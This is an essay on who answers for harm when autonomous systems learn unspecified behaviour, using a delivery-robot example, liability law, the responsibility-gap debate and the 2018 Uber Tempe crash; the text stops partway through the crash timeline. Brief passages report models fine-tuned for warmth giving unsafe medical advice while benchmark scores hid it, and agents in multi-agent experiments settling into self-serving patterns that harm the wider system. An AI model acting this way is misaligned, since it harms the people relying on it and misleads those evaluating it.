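# Who answers when an autonomous system learns to do something nobody specified: sharing responsibility among developers, operators, users and insurers

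## Learned behaviour nobody specified, and who might answer for it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person approving each step, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a software agent that books travel or writes code. When one of them harms somebody, people have to work out who caused the harm, who should have prevented it, who owes an explanation and who pays. These questions are much older than computers, and lawyers and philosophers worked out most of their answers for machines whose designers had decided beforehand what the machine would do. Many autonomous systems now get much of their behaviour from training, and they sometimes do harm in a way that nobody who built, ran or used them had described.

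### From written rules to learned behaviour

In conventional software, programmers write the rules. If a delivery robot running such software drives through a red light, an engineer can find the code that governs traffic lights and see what is wrong with it. In machine learning, training replaces many of these hand-written rules. The developer, meaning the firm that designs and trains the system, supplies examples, or lets the system attempt a task many times and scores each attempt. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the scores. Learned behaviour is what the system does because of this training, without a programmer having written a rule for it.

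Engineers cannot simply read the learned rule from the model's weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that these models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. They add that the training score often captures only part of what the developer wants.

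A system can also learn a wrong rule that appears to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a system that learns to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training pictures stands in snow, and the huskies appear in towns. The system may learn to identify wolves by the snow and then label a wolf in a town street a husky. Nobody specified this rule, and testing it on similar pictures would not expose the mistake, because the rule works on them.

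More testing helps, up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street (wet or dry, lit or dark, a dog or no dog) make 1,048,576 combinations, and a developer who tried one a minute without a break would need about two years. Simulation is faster, but a simulator contains only the features somebody thought to put in. Test scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

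### A robot takes a shortcut

An invented example, close to real practice, can illustrate most of the important distinctions. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* describes small rolling robots that use sidewalks and crosswalks in the Virginia county while people monitor them remotely.

Suppose a developer trains such a robot with a score that rises for quick deliveries and falls for collisions. A delivery company buys forty of them and runs them in a town. A paved service yard behind a supermarket joins two streets. One morning a robot carrying groceries cuts through the yard, which saves four minutes. A shop worker backs out of a rear door with a stack of crates, trips over the robot and breaks her wrist. No design document, test or instruction covered service yards, so the yard was an unspecified context. The robot could have come to take this route in three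 different ways.

If the developer froze the weights before sale, the robot was disposed to cut through yards from the start, but this showed only when it came to a town with yards. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution failure, a failure on inputs unlike those in training. It is the easiest kind to investigate, since anyone with the same model and sensor readings has a fair chance of reproducing it.

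Or perhaps the robots kept learning. They recorded their journey times and adjusted their preferences each night, and after six weeks of quick trips the whole fleet favoured the yard. Even careful tests before sale would have examined a different system from the one running on the morning of the accident, which the operator's own streets and customers had helped to shape. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for a related change in AI agents, whose behaviour shifts as interactions accumulate. A system with frozen weights can also drift in this way if its memory keeps growing.

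In the remaining version, each robot behaves acceptably alone. But on a busy Friday, a dozen robots from two rival companies choose the yard at once. Each stops to let the others pass, and together they block the rear exit. The worker falls while climbing over them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and that the failures often take time to emerge and spread. It therefore proposes assembling all the agents in a controlled environment and letting them interact over many rounds. In experiments for *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that shared scarce resources or met repeatedly settled into patterns that served their own objectives and harmed the system as a whole.

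Neither delivery company can make its rival take part in a joint test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that compounding failures across many agents call for measures that no single party can carry out. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

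### Who knew what, and who could have changed it

The broken wrist involves six parties. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, is the firm that puts the system to work and runs it, here the delivery company. The user is whoever gives the system a task or rides in it, here the customer. A safety team may work for the developer or the operator.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
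|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test scores, known weaknesses; little about this town | The training, built-in limits, the manual, later updates |
| Safety team | Risk assessments, near-miss reports | Safeguards and alarms; its advice to delay a release or suspend a route |
| Operator | The town, the routes, the trip logs; little about the model's inner workings | No-go areas, the number of robots per remote monitor, whether to run them at all |
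| User | An address and a grocery order | Almost nothing after placing the order |
| Insurer | Past claims, the operator's answers on its application | The premium, the exclusions, the conditions of cover |
| Victim | The yard and its doors | How she comes out of the door |

Reed and colleagues describe knowledge as scattered in the same way across AI supply chains. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able, yet they fit it to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a weakness found further up the chain. Because no party knows everything relevant, Reed and colleagues want responsibility to follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, though the regulated firm that uses the AI would remain primarily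 responsible. They are writing about duties to regulators, but the same difficulty arises when a victim sues.

Some statutes on delivery robots already distinguish between these roles. Utah's, as published by Counsel Stack, excludes the person who requests a delivery from its definition of an operator. Florida's, as published on the Florida Senate's website, allows a delivery robot on the sidewalk only if its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. Neither text requires the customer to control or monitor the robot.

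### What "responsible" can mean

People say that somebody "is responsible" for an accident and mean at least five different things.

People who call someone responsible for an accident may mean only that the person caused it. But an accident can have many causes. The worker would not have fallen without the developer's training method, the operator's decision to serve that street, the customer's order or her own stack of crates. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute that nobody can say who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and investigators found it hard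 to blame any single person.

Or they may mean a duty, which exists before anything goes wrong. The encyclopedia takes a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which a programmer wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. The programmer never considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one. The program consisted entirely of ordinary written rules, so unspecified contexts can arise without machine learning. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer ought to have thought about the patient, whatever the law required. The delivery company has a comparable duty to look at where its robots go.

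Blame has stricter conditions. According to the encyclopedia, most accounts require that the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Learned behaviour makes the control and knowledge conditions harder to meet. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it opens a "responsibility gap", where a harm seems to call for someone to blame but nobody meets the conditions. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame despite having little control over the system a "moral crumple zone". In the robot's case, the obvious candidate is the employee watching a dozen video feeds at once.

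Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and respond to it. A developer that did everything right can still have a duty to explain to the worker why the robot entered the yard, and to change the route planner for the next worker's sake. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, uses "accountability" for something similar and contrasts it with liability. Once the law has found one party to pay, the others may feel excused, but everyone connected with the outcome can be answerable together.

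Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate a victim or bear another legal sanction. It must rest on a legal rule, but that rule need not require blame, so a company can owe money for an accident that no fair observer would blame it for.

### The legal terms, on the same robot

*Negligence* is failure to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take against a foreseeable risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, the worker must show that the defendant owed her a duty, breached it, and so caused a kind of injury that the law recognises and the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The operator's defence is much weaker if its logs had shown the robot crossing the yard for six weeks than if the robot first entered the yard on the morning of the injury.

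The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) sets out three kinds of *product defect*. A robot with a cracked camera has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its own design. A whole fleet has a design defect if a reasonable alternative, such as a built-in list of permitted routes, would have reduced a foreseeable risk; most US courts weigh the cost of the safer design against its benefit. A manual that omits service yards may be a warning defect. The learned shortcut fits the manufacturing category badly, since every robot in the fleet is exactly as the developer built it. Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that US law already requires makers to keep track of risks that emerge after the sale, and that this duty suits products that learn from their users.

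Under *strict liability*, the worker could recover from the seller of a defective robot without proving negligence. She must still prove the defect, and in design cases courts weigh costs and benefits, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In the taskforce's view, strict product liability covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not pure software. The same route planner, sold as a phone app that sent a human courier through the yard, would probably not be covered.

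*Liability for an employee's acts* makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. If the person monitoring the robot remotely was watching a film when it turned into the yard, the delivery company owes the worker compensation for that carelessness. Whittaker reports that nobody can be liable in this way for what the AI itself does, because AI is not a legal person in English law.

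*Comparative fault* divides damages in proportion to each party's fault. Say the worker's loss is $100,000 and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the operator and 10% on her for walking backwards with a blocked view. She recovers $90,000. English courts reach a similar result through contributory negligence, which can reduce an injured person's damages. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that it is never a complete defence.

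*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one liable party. Ontario's statute, quoted by the Law Commission of Ontario, requires courts to determine each wrongdoer's degree of fault but still makes each one liable to the victim for the whole sum. Under such a rule, the worker can collect all $90,000 from the delivery company without pursuing the developer.

*Recourse* is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover money from others who share liability. Lawyers often call it contribution, the term used in the torts text on Open Casebook. The delivery company would claim $60,000 back from the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the company bears the full $90,000, so the risk of an insolvent wrongdoer falls on another wrongdoer rather than the victim. The two firms can change how they divide the loss between themselves by contract. If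 the delivery company promised in its purchase agreement to cover the developer's losses, it cannot recover the $60,000. Contract is the main way of allocating AI risk within supply chains, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

*Liability insurance* pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, up to a limit, in return for a premium. Florida and Arlington both require at least $100,000 of cover for delivery robots, which would be enough to pay the worker's claim but probably not one for a spinal injury. If no rule makes the delivery company liable, its insurer owes the worker nothing.

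### Whether existing law fits

Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI, for two main reasons. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially when companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty, and when several agents interact, it may be hard to establish even when and how the failure occurred. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more strongly that liability rules depend on fairly stable technology, traceable causes and identifiable human agency, all of which are increasingly lacking with AI systems.

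The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is far more confident, concluding in a non-binding statement that English law can largely handle AI harms without a special regime. Pinsent Masons quotes its view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The taskforce mainly asks whether English law has rules that apply, and it does. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with whether anyone can establish the facts that those rules require. Much also depends on how a court describes the accident when it applies the words "of the kind". It is plainly foreseeable that a delivery robot might some day trip a pedestrian on an unexpected route, but a court that asks whether this model would come to prefer this yard will find for the defendants, because that was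 not foreseeable. Learned behaviour makes the choice of description matter more, because the behaviour, described in detail, will nearly always be a surprise to somebody.

In either case, the worker still has to prove the claim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability for negligence cases. In product cases, the doctrine lets a court infer a defect from how a product failed, without the victim having to identify the faulty part.

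There are three broad ways to deal with the worker's loss. A court can divide responsibility according to what each party knew and did, as in the 60, 30 and 10 per cent split above, but this takes evidence about the inside of a learned system that victims seldom have. A statute can assign responsibility in advance to one party, such as the operator, which must then pay regardless of how a court would have divided it. The victim then knows where to send the claim, but the operator may pay for the developer's mistake unless the law gives it recourse. Or the parties can insure the loss, so that many premiums cover a few accidents, although insurers have trouble pricing behaviour that nobody can predict. These approaches can be combined. A law can name the operator, oblige it to insure, and let the insurer recover part of the payout from the developer.

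## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there is no fault to divide when harm is caused by a growing class of machines, mainly those that keep learning while they work. If that is right, a court could not justify putting 60% of the fault for the delivery robot's accident on the developer and 30% on the operator, and anyone it blamed would be a scapegoat.

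### The argument in five steps

Matthias does not number the steps, but they come to this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she controlled it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Nobody controls a machine without being able to predict what it will do.
3. The people who make and run a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
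4. So they are not responsible for what it does.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

On Matthias's account, an operating manual transfers control of a device from the manufacturer to the operator by listing the device's predicted behaviour in normal use. The operator is responsible for the results if the device behaves as predicted, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. The test works even for a candle, whose manual exists only as common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

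No manual mentioned the trip through the service yard, so on this test the developer should answer for it. Matthias thinks that would be unjust if the robot learned the shortcut after it was put into use, because the developer could not have predicted it either.

### A rover, a lift, a diagnosis and a robot dog

Matthias starts with a machine that does not learn. A NASA technician is steering a Mars rover by remote control in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society as a whole bears the cost. Matthias then gives the rover a memory. It stores video of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. The rover falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm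 was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted partly on data it had gathered after landing.

The next machine is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but that doesn't rule out a long wait for one person on a particular morning. Another system looks for lung cancer in microscope images, in places with no senior pathologist. Its makers tuned it to miss almost no cancers, which means it raises more false alarms, and these harm patients. Finally, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own gait. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping it runs into a small child.

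The cancer system is a poor example for the argument. Its programmer knew there would be false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers, a decision the programmer can defend to a patient. Matthias excuses the programmer for having done the best anyone could, but that is a defence of due care, which would apply equally to a machine that never learned anything.

The lift and dog examples also support the argument less than they seem to. An ordinary hand-written rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have fetched the executive, whatever the neural network had learned, and a speed limit would have slowed the dog. The rover is the hard case, because nobody can write a rule against holes that look like safe ground.

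### How much the makers can predict

Matthias supports the claim about prediction with a history of programming, in which the move from written rules to learned weights is only one step. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can also remove the separation between training and use, so the machine has to make mistakes while in use to improve. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Software agents and mobile robots act where their makers cannot see them. Human supervision does not restore control if the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast, like a computer running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

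This argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. It applies fully to the version of the delivery robot that adjusted its preferences every night, but much less to the version with frozen weights, which a developer can at least test in the form that customers will receive. The claim that nobody can predict the machine is therefore truer of some products than of others.

People can limit the damage a machine does without predicting its every movement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, allow that a self-driving car with no human supervisor may still be under meaningful human control if it keeps to a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable encounters. Similarly, the operator of a delivery robot can draw no-go areas, reduce the fleet or switch it off. Having these means seems enough for blame when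 the operator knew of the kind of danger and the limit was easy to impose. It is not enough when nobody had reason to think about the place where the harm occurred, or when the limit would defeat the machine's purpose. Matthias points out, for example, that a rule requiring a pathologist to check every diagnosis is no use in a village without a pathologist.

### Giving up the machines

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. The slide's premise, that "a computer can never be held accountable", is close to Matthias's position, but its conclusion is the opposite, that a computer must never make a management decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007.

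Matthias replies that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple, checkable programs, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. This may be true of the technology as a whole, but people decide whether to use each machine separately. A town can want cancer screening and still refuse robots that teach themselves new routes. A developer that could have sold a frozen version of its machine cannot claim it had no alternative to one that keeps learning.

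### Responsible for the release, or for the harm

Matthias concedes in a footnote to the lift example that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not warn properly of their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but his critics have focused mainly on it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for the decision to put a vehicle on public roads if she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the technology's developers, who have less power over it. On this view, unpredictability can count against a person who knew about it and went ahead.

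Cases in which everybody was careful are harder. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), a doctoral thesis in philosophy at the University of York, gives several hypothetical examples. In one, a care home uses robots to help residents out of their chairs. The makers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adapt their pressure and speed to each person. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

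Porter accepts that in some such cases people lack the usual control and knowledge when the harm happens, but she denies that this settles who is responsible. Someone delegated the task to the machine, and responsibility for the consequences goes back to that decision. In practice, two groups make that decision and so share the responsibility. One hands over the task on the ground, as the care home's manager did, and the other designs, constrains and approves the system for that purpose.

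She then separates two questions that Matthias treats as one. The first is whether the harm is attributable to these people, so that others may judge them for it, and the second is whether they are to blame. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the likelihood and severity of the risk and left out moral values, or if the purpose did not justify exposing people to the risk. Lifting frail residents safely is a good purpose, and it spares the staff exhausting work. Saving four minutes on a grocery delivery is a much weaker purpose, so on Porter's test the delivery company could be to blame even though its checks were thorough.

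Whether responsibility covers the release alone or the harm as well makes a practical difference. Suppose companies in two towns buy the same model of robot and make the same checks, but a robot injures a worker in only one town. If the companies are responsible only for releasing the robots, they are in the same moral position, and the injured worker has no complaint that people in the other town don't also have. Porter's account connects the company to her particular injury. The drawback is that careful people can be judged for events they could not have foreseen, which Matthias wanted to avoid.

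### The case that there is no gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, because the system is autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify and reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible, however autonomous the vehicle is, and recklessness or malice would only make her conduct worse. A gap could therefore arise only where people took due care, and Königs says that believers in the gap have yet to describe a case in which people did so and the machine's autonomy is what excuses them.

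This also answers the common worry that responsibility gaps would encourage carelessness, because nobody can benefit from a gap by being careless if gaps never cover careless people. Königs adds that even a blameless person might justly have to pay for damage, so victims would not necessarily go uncompensated when nobody is to blame.

Königs counts Johannes Himmelreich among those who deny that responsibility gaps emerge. Himmelreich's 2019 definition of a gap adds the condition that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that whether this condition is met depends on which human one imagines. A courier who pushed a trolley through the service yard and tripped the worker might have been careless, or might have done nothing wrong.

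In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) opposes both those who would halt the technology because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it. Tigard argues that we can extend our ways of holding others responsible to the machines themselves, by imposing sanctions on an AI system and correcting the bad patterns it has acquired. This is sensible advice for whoever maintains the delivery robot, but it is a weak answer to the worker because it gives her no explanation and no money.

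All this makes due care very important, and nobody has quite settled what due care means for learned behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem in response to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous systems to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would require the tolerance for failure to be as low as is technologically feasible. But the comparison assumes that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. A purely technical threshold also leaves engineers to judge their own conduct. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on the profession's opinion.

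This seems the most serious weakness in the denial. Königs is right that carelessness is no excuse, but that helps the worker only if someone can say what a careful developer would have done about service yards. Until there is a standard for this, it will look to her much as if nobody is responsible.

Others accept that the gap exists but disagree about whether it matters. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome, and that autonomous machines have the advantage of letting us embrace them. Champagne replies to Königs in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be right about what the words mean, but it affects the dispute less than it seems to, because Königs had already considered a definition that makes every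 gap a problem. He said that if people adopted it, he would simply claim that there are no gaps.

### Many hands

Königs's engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. Königs set up the case this way to exclude the problem of many hands, familiar from the Therac-25. Real products involve more people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with a driver, an automated driving system from the manufacturer, digital components from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from thousands of other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. Each of these people and organizations may have a fair excuse.

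Large bureaucracies and companies were causing harms for which no individual was clearly culpable before learning machines existed. Dennis Thompson described this problem in 1980 for public officials, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to argue that Matthias was wrong to blame machine learning, or at least to blame it alone. AI adds more contributors and systems that are harder to explain.

Scattered knowledge is still different from missing knowledge. One test is whether everyone involved would have predicted the accident if they had met beforehand and shared their files. In the case of the robots that, over six weeks, came to favour the yard, the developer knew that the model was optimising for shorter journey times, the operator had the trip logs, and the supermarket knew that its staff backed out of that door with their arms full. Together they could have predicted an injury, though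 not its date. With the rover's hole, the knowledge was missing, because people at NASA would not have known about it even if they had all met.

Sharing responsibility can help when the necessary knowledge is scattered among several people, but it looks useless when nobody has that knowledge. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, raise this objection against collective responsibility for algorithmic decisions in general. They argue that if no single person has the necessary knowledge and control, no group of people has them either. Their argument fails for the yard, where the group would have known something that none of its members did, but it holds for the rover.

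### Four gaps, and which of them sharing can fill

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in *culpability*, where nobody can legitimately be blamed. *Moral accountability* is roughly the duty to explain oneself. A doctor has trouble meeting it when she cannot explain to a patient how her diagnostic software reached its result. *Public accountability* is the corresponding duty of public bodies. Officials weaken it when they leave decisions to private contractors. Some US states, for example, allocated welfare benefits using software from contractors who could not or would not explain its failures. *Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. To illustrate a gap in it, they imagine a manager in a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their bad effects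 are not her job.

The table applies the four gaps to the delivery robot. Its last column is an assessment of what sharing could do about each.

| Gap | What it looks like after the accident | Can sharing fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Developer and operator each took due care, and nobody is to blame | Only if several parties made small mistakes; otherwise there is no blame to share |
| Moral accountability | Nobody explains to the worker why the robot was in the yard | Largely, if each party explains its own part and somebody puts the parts together |
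| Public accountability | The town that permitted the robots cannot say how they choose routes | Poorly; residents need one office that must answer, with a right to the companies' information |
| Active responsibility | Everyone assumed that somebody else was checking the yards | Yes, if the parties divide the checks before the robots start work |

In the culpability row, the mistakes may be small. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare such mistakes to pollution, where it would probably make no sense to hold individuals liable for their tiny shares, although one can still blame them. Explanations also have limits, because a company may keep its design secret to retain customers, and even a model that experts can understand after an accident may have been unpredictable before it. Adding participants can weaken public accountability, since a citizen who finds an error in her data may not know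 which of many agencies to approach.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating better liability law as a complete solution. A rule that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault does nothing for the other responsibility gaps, and rich companies may treat compensation as a running cost. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions so that it responds to the right human reasons. For every relevant action of the system, at least one person should also understand the system's abilities and limits, accept that others may hold her responsible for what it does, and be able to fulfil that role. This condition is demanding, but an employer can check whether it is met before the system goes into service.

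### Answering for harm without fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener gives a different reply. He accepts Matthias's claim that careful people are blameless but denies that they are therefore not responsible. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death has nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the family an answer, the core of which might be "I did my best, but I failed". The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure them that he took care.

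Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and argues that a person is answerable for a harm, even without fault, if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The argument rests on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. For example, a parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had reason not to hit anyone, and now that he has hit someone, the next best thing he can do includes answering for it.

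When a surprising detail means that nobody is to blame for a learning machine's accident, the people who had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm are still answerable for it. Everyone who works on a sidewalk robot, for example, has an obligation to guard against its knocking people over, and they don't need to have foreseen the particular yard, door or stack of crates involved.

Answerability can also extend to many people. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The crash would not have happened without both the software error and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in refusing to divide responsibility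 into portions. Their contributions may differ in size, which the methods of calculating shares can address, but this affects only how strong each person's duty to answer is. Answerability differs from compensation in this respect, because the sums that several defendants pay should add up to the victim's loss, whereas one party's explanation does not reduce what another has to explain.

Kiener therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and admits that abundance is awkward, because a victim cannot question hundreds of engineers, testers, managers and regulators, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution may be for somebody to volunteer. In the earlier *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener asks whether a person can take responsibility just by declaring it, as people give permission by consenting. Critics objected that a declaration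 cannot create responsibility from nothing. With the newer theory, Kiener can reply that the volunteer was already answerable, and that stepping forward makes it fair for others to turn to her. Trystan Goetze argued similarly in 2022 that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm.

An obvious objection is that answerability demands too little. The worker with the broken wrist may get sincere explanations but no wages. Kiener separates answerability from legal strict liability, so the theory does not settle who pays her. It does explain why a developer that took every precaution cannot simply blame the robot. Kiener also suggests that a fair practice of answering might remove the need for blame unless the answers reveal a fault. That seems optimistic about companies, whose lawyers may advise them to explain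 as little as possible.

### Duties before, blame after

Kiener's condition, like nearly every promising reply to Matthias, depends on obligations that existed before the accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes looking back to establish who was at fault from looking ahead to settle what each person ought to do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call these passive and active responsibility. The two are easy to confuse because both are divided among several parties.

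Blame depends on what happened and on what each party knew and did. If everyone took due care, there is no blame to divide. Duties exist whether or not there is an accident, and the parties can assign them until every known task has an owner. Duties also need not be split like a debt, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same task, which is often wise for a safety check. And someone can breach a duty without anyone being hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a liability scheme does not penalise risky behaviour without provable harm, so near misses go unpunished.

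To assign a duty, people need to know only the kind of danger and who is best placed to deal with it. For self-driving vehicles, Kiener says that software engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try atypical situations, interface designers should make the system's state and risks clear, users should keep to the prescribed limits, and executives should not let commercial goals override safety. For the delivery robot, the developer might have to report any change in how the fleet chooses routes, and the operator might have to compare each week's routes with the map and visit any new places. The customer would only have to give a correct address.

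Such duties can turn some of Matthias's blameless accidents into ordinary negligence. If the operator was required to check new routes every week and did not, its ignorance of the yard is no excuse after six weeks. A weekly check may also give one person both the developer's knowledge and the operator's, which removes the ignorance caused by splitting that knowledge between them before anyone is hurt. But a list of duties can also turn a junior employee into a moral crumple zone, so whoever is assigned a duty needs the time, information and authority to carry it out.

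No list will cover everything, because a complete one would need a complete description of what the system should do. *Mind the gaps* (2020), by McDermid, Morgan, Porter and colleagues, traces the trouble partly to a semantic gap, meaning that the normal conditions for fully specifying an autonomous system's intended functions are missing. The paper distinguishes this from the responsibility gap and from a liability gap in the law. Some accidents will therefore happen even though every party did its duty. The worker's injury, on the morning the robot first entered the yard, may be one of them. The parties still owe her an answer, but there may be no blame to divide, though her loss remains. In a footnote about the remote-controlled rover, Matthias named taxation and insurance as ways to spread the cost of such losses across society.

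## Uber's test car in Tempe: blame falls on the backup driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors, computers and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the car, sitting in the driving seat as the backup driver. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. Uber developed the driving system, operated the car and employed the driver, so responsibility should have been easier to divide than it was for the delivery robot.

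The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for what happened. The agency looks for causes in order to prevent further accidents. It does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

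### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself along a fixed test route, just under the 45 mph speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, walking across the road from the left. The table is based on the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement, or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
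| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between travelling along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
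| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

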